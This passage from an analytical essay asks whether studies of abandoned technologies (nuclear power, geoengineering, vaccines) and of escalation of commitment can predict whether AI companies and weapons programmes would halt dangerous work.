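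A few scientists can have great influence while a field is small. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years. Restrictions can also reinforce themselves. With fewer nuclear plants under construction, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and high costs then discouraged new orders. Opponents of geoengineering experiments cited a lack of evidence about safety, though the experiments might have supplied that evidence.

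AI Impacts' main reason for doubting its own conclusions is that perhaps nobody in a position to act found these technologies very attractive. Faster vaccines would have saved many lives, but Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more by selling them two months earlier. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company cannot charge for. AI Impacts therefore does not know whether the incentive in its cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. Some incentive did exist, since switching from coal to nuclear power could have saved the United States tens of billions of dollars a year.

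Both surveys also selected technologies because people had delayed or abandoned them, so neither can show how often restraint succeeds. To measure that, researchers would need to list the technologies that people were seriously considering at a particular date, collect estimates of their value from the time, and follow every technology on the list. Maas's count of nuclear weapons programmes comes closest because it includes successful programmes, but it covers only one technology.

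AI Impacts also thinks some of this caution was a mistake, and calls public support for current nuclear safety rules badly misguided. Even if it is wrong about this, a society that can stop technologies will not necessarily stop the most dangerous ones.

### Applying the results to weapons programmes and AI companies

Staw's students had nothing at stake when they decided the future of an imaginary company. Leaders of weapons programmes and AI companies have careers, colleagues and public reputations at stake, which could make them more committed, though their experience and access to expert advice could offset this. The behaviour of executives in the study by Boulding and colleagues suggests that experience does not eliminate overcommitment.

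A more serious difference is that the experiments concern failing projects, while the case for stopping a dangerous technology often arises when it is succeeding. The Manhattan Project was close to a working bomb when its scientists learned that Germany had none, and OpenAI slowed work on a model because it had become too good at hacking. Someone who continues such a project may simply want the expected gains. Research on escalation applies better to projects that have lost their purpose, and to arguments such as James Byrnes's about the money already spent on the bomb.

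Like the small drug companies, AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic depend on one kind of product, but each has several models. If the drug results apply to them, they should find it fairly easy to give up a single model and very hard to give up developing AI. The short pauses of 2026 are consistent with the first prediction but do not test the second. Drug companies also face a regulator that can refuse approval after a trial, whereas AI developers still judge many of their own results. Weapons programmes are even less like drug companies, because they do not need to sell anything and a government can keep paying for a weapon of doubtful use.

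The surveys cover technologies closer in importance to AI, but outsiders may find AI harder to restrain. AI Impacts points out that people can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction, while a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Partial success may also help less with AI. Halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the waste, but a single very powerful AI system might be enough to cause a global disaster.

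The advice to bring in a new decision-maker probably carries over best, since leaders in any organisation can become attached to their own decisions. A new leader may still continue an inherited project, as Truman did with the atomic bomb, or end it, as de Klerk did when he had South Africa's nuclear weapons dismantled. A new chief executive at an AI company would have no earlier decision to defend, but would face the same competitors and investors as the old one.
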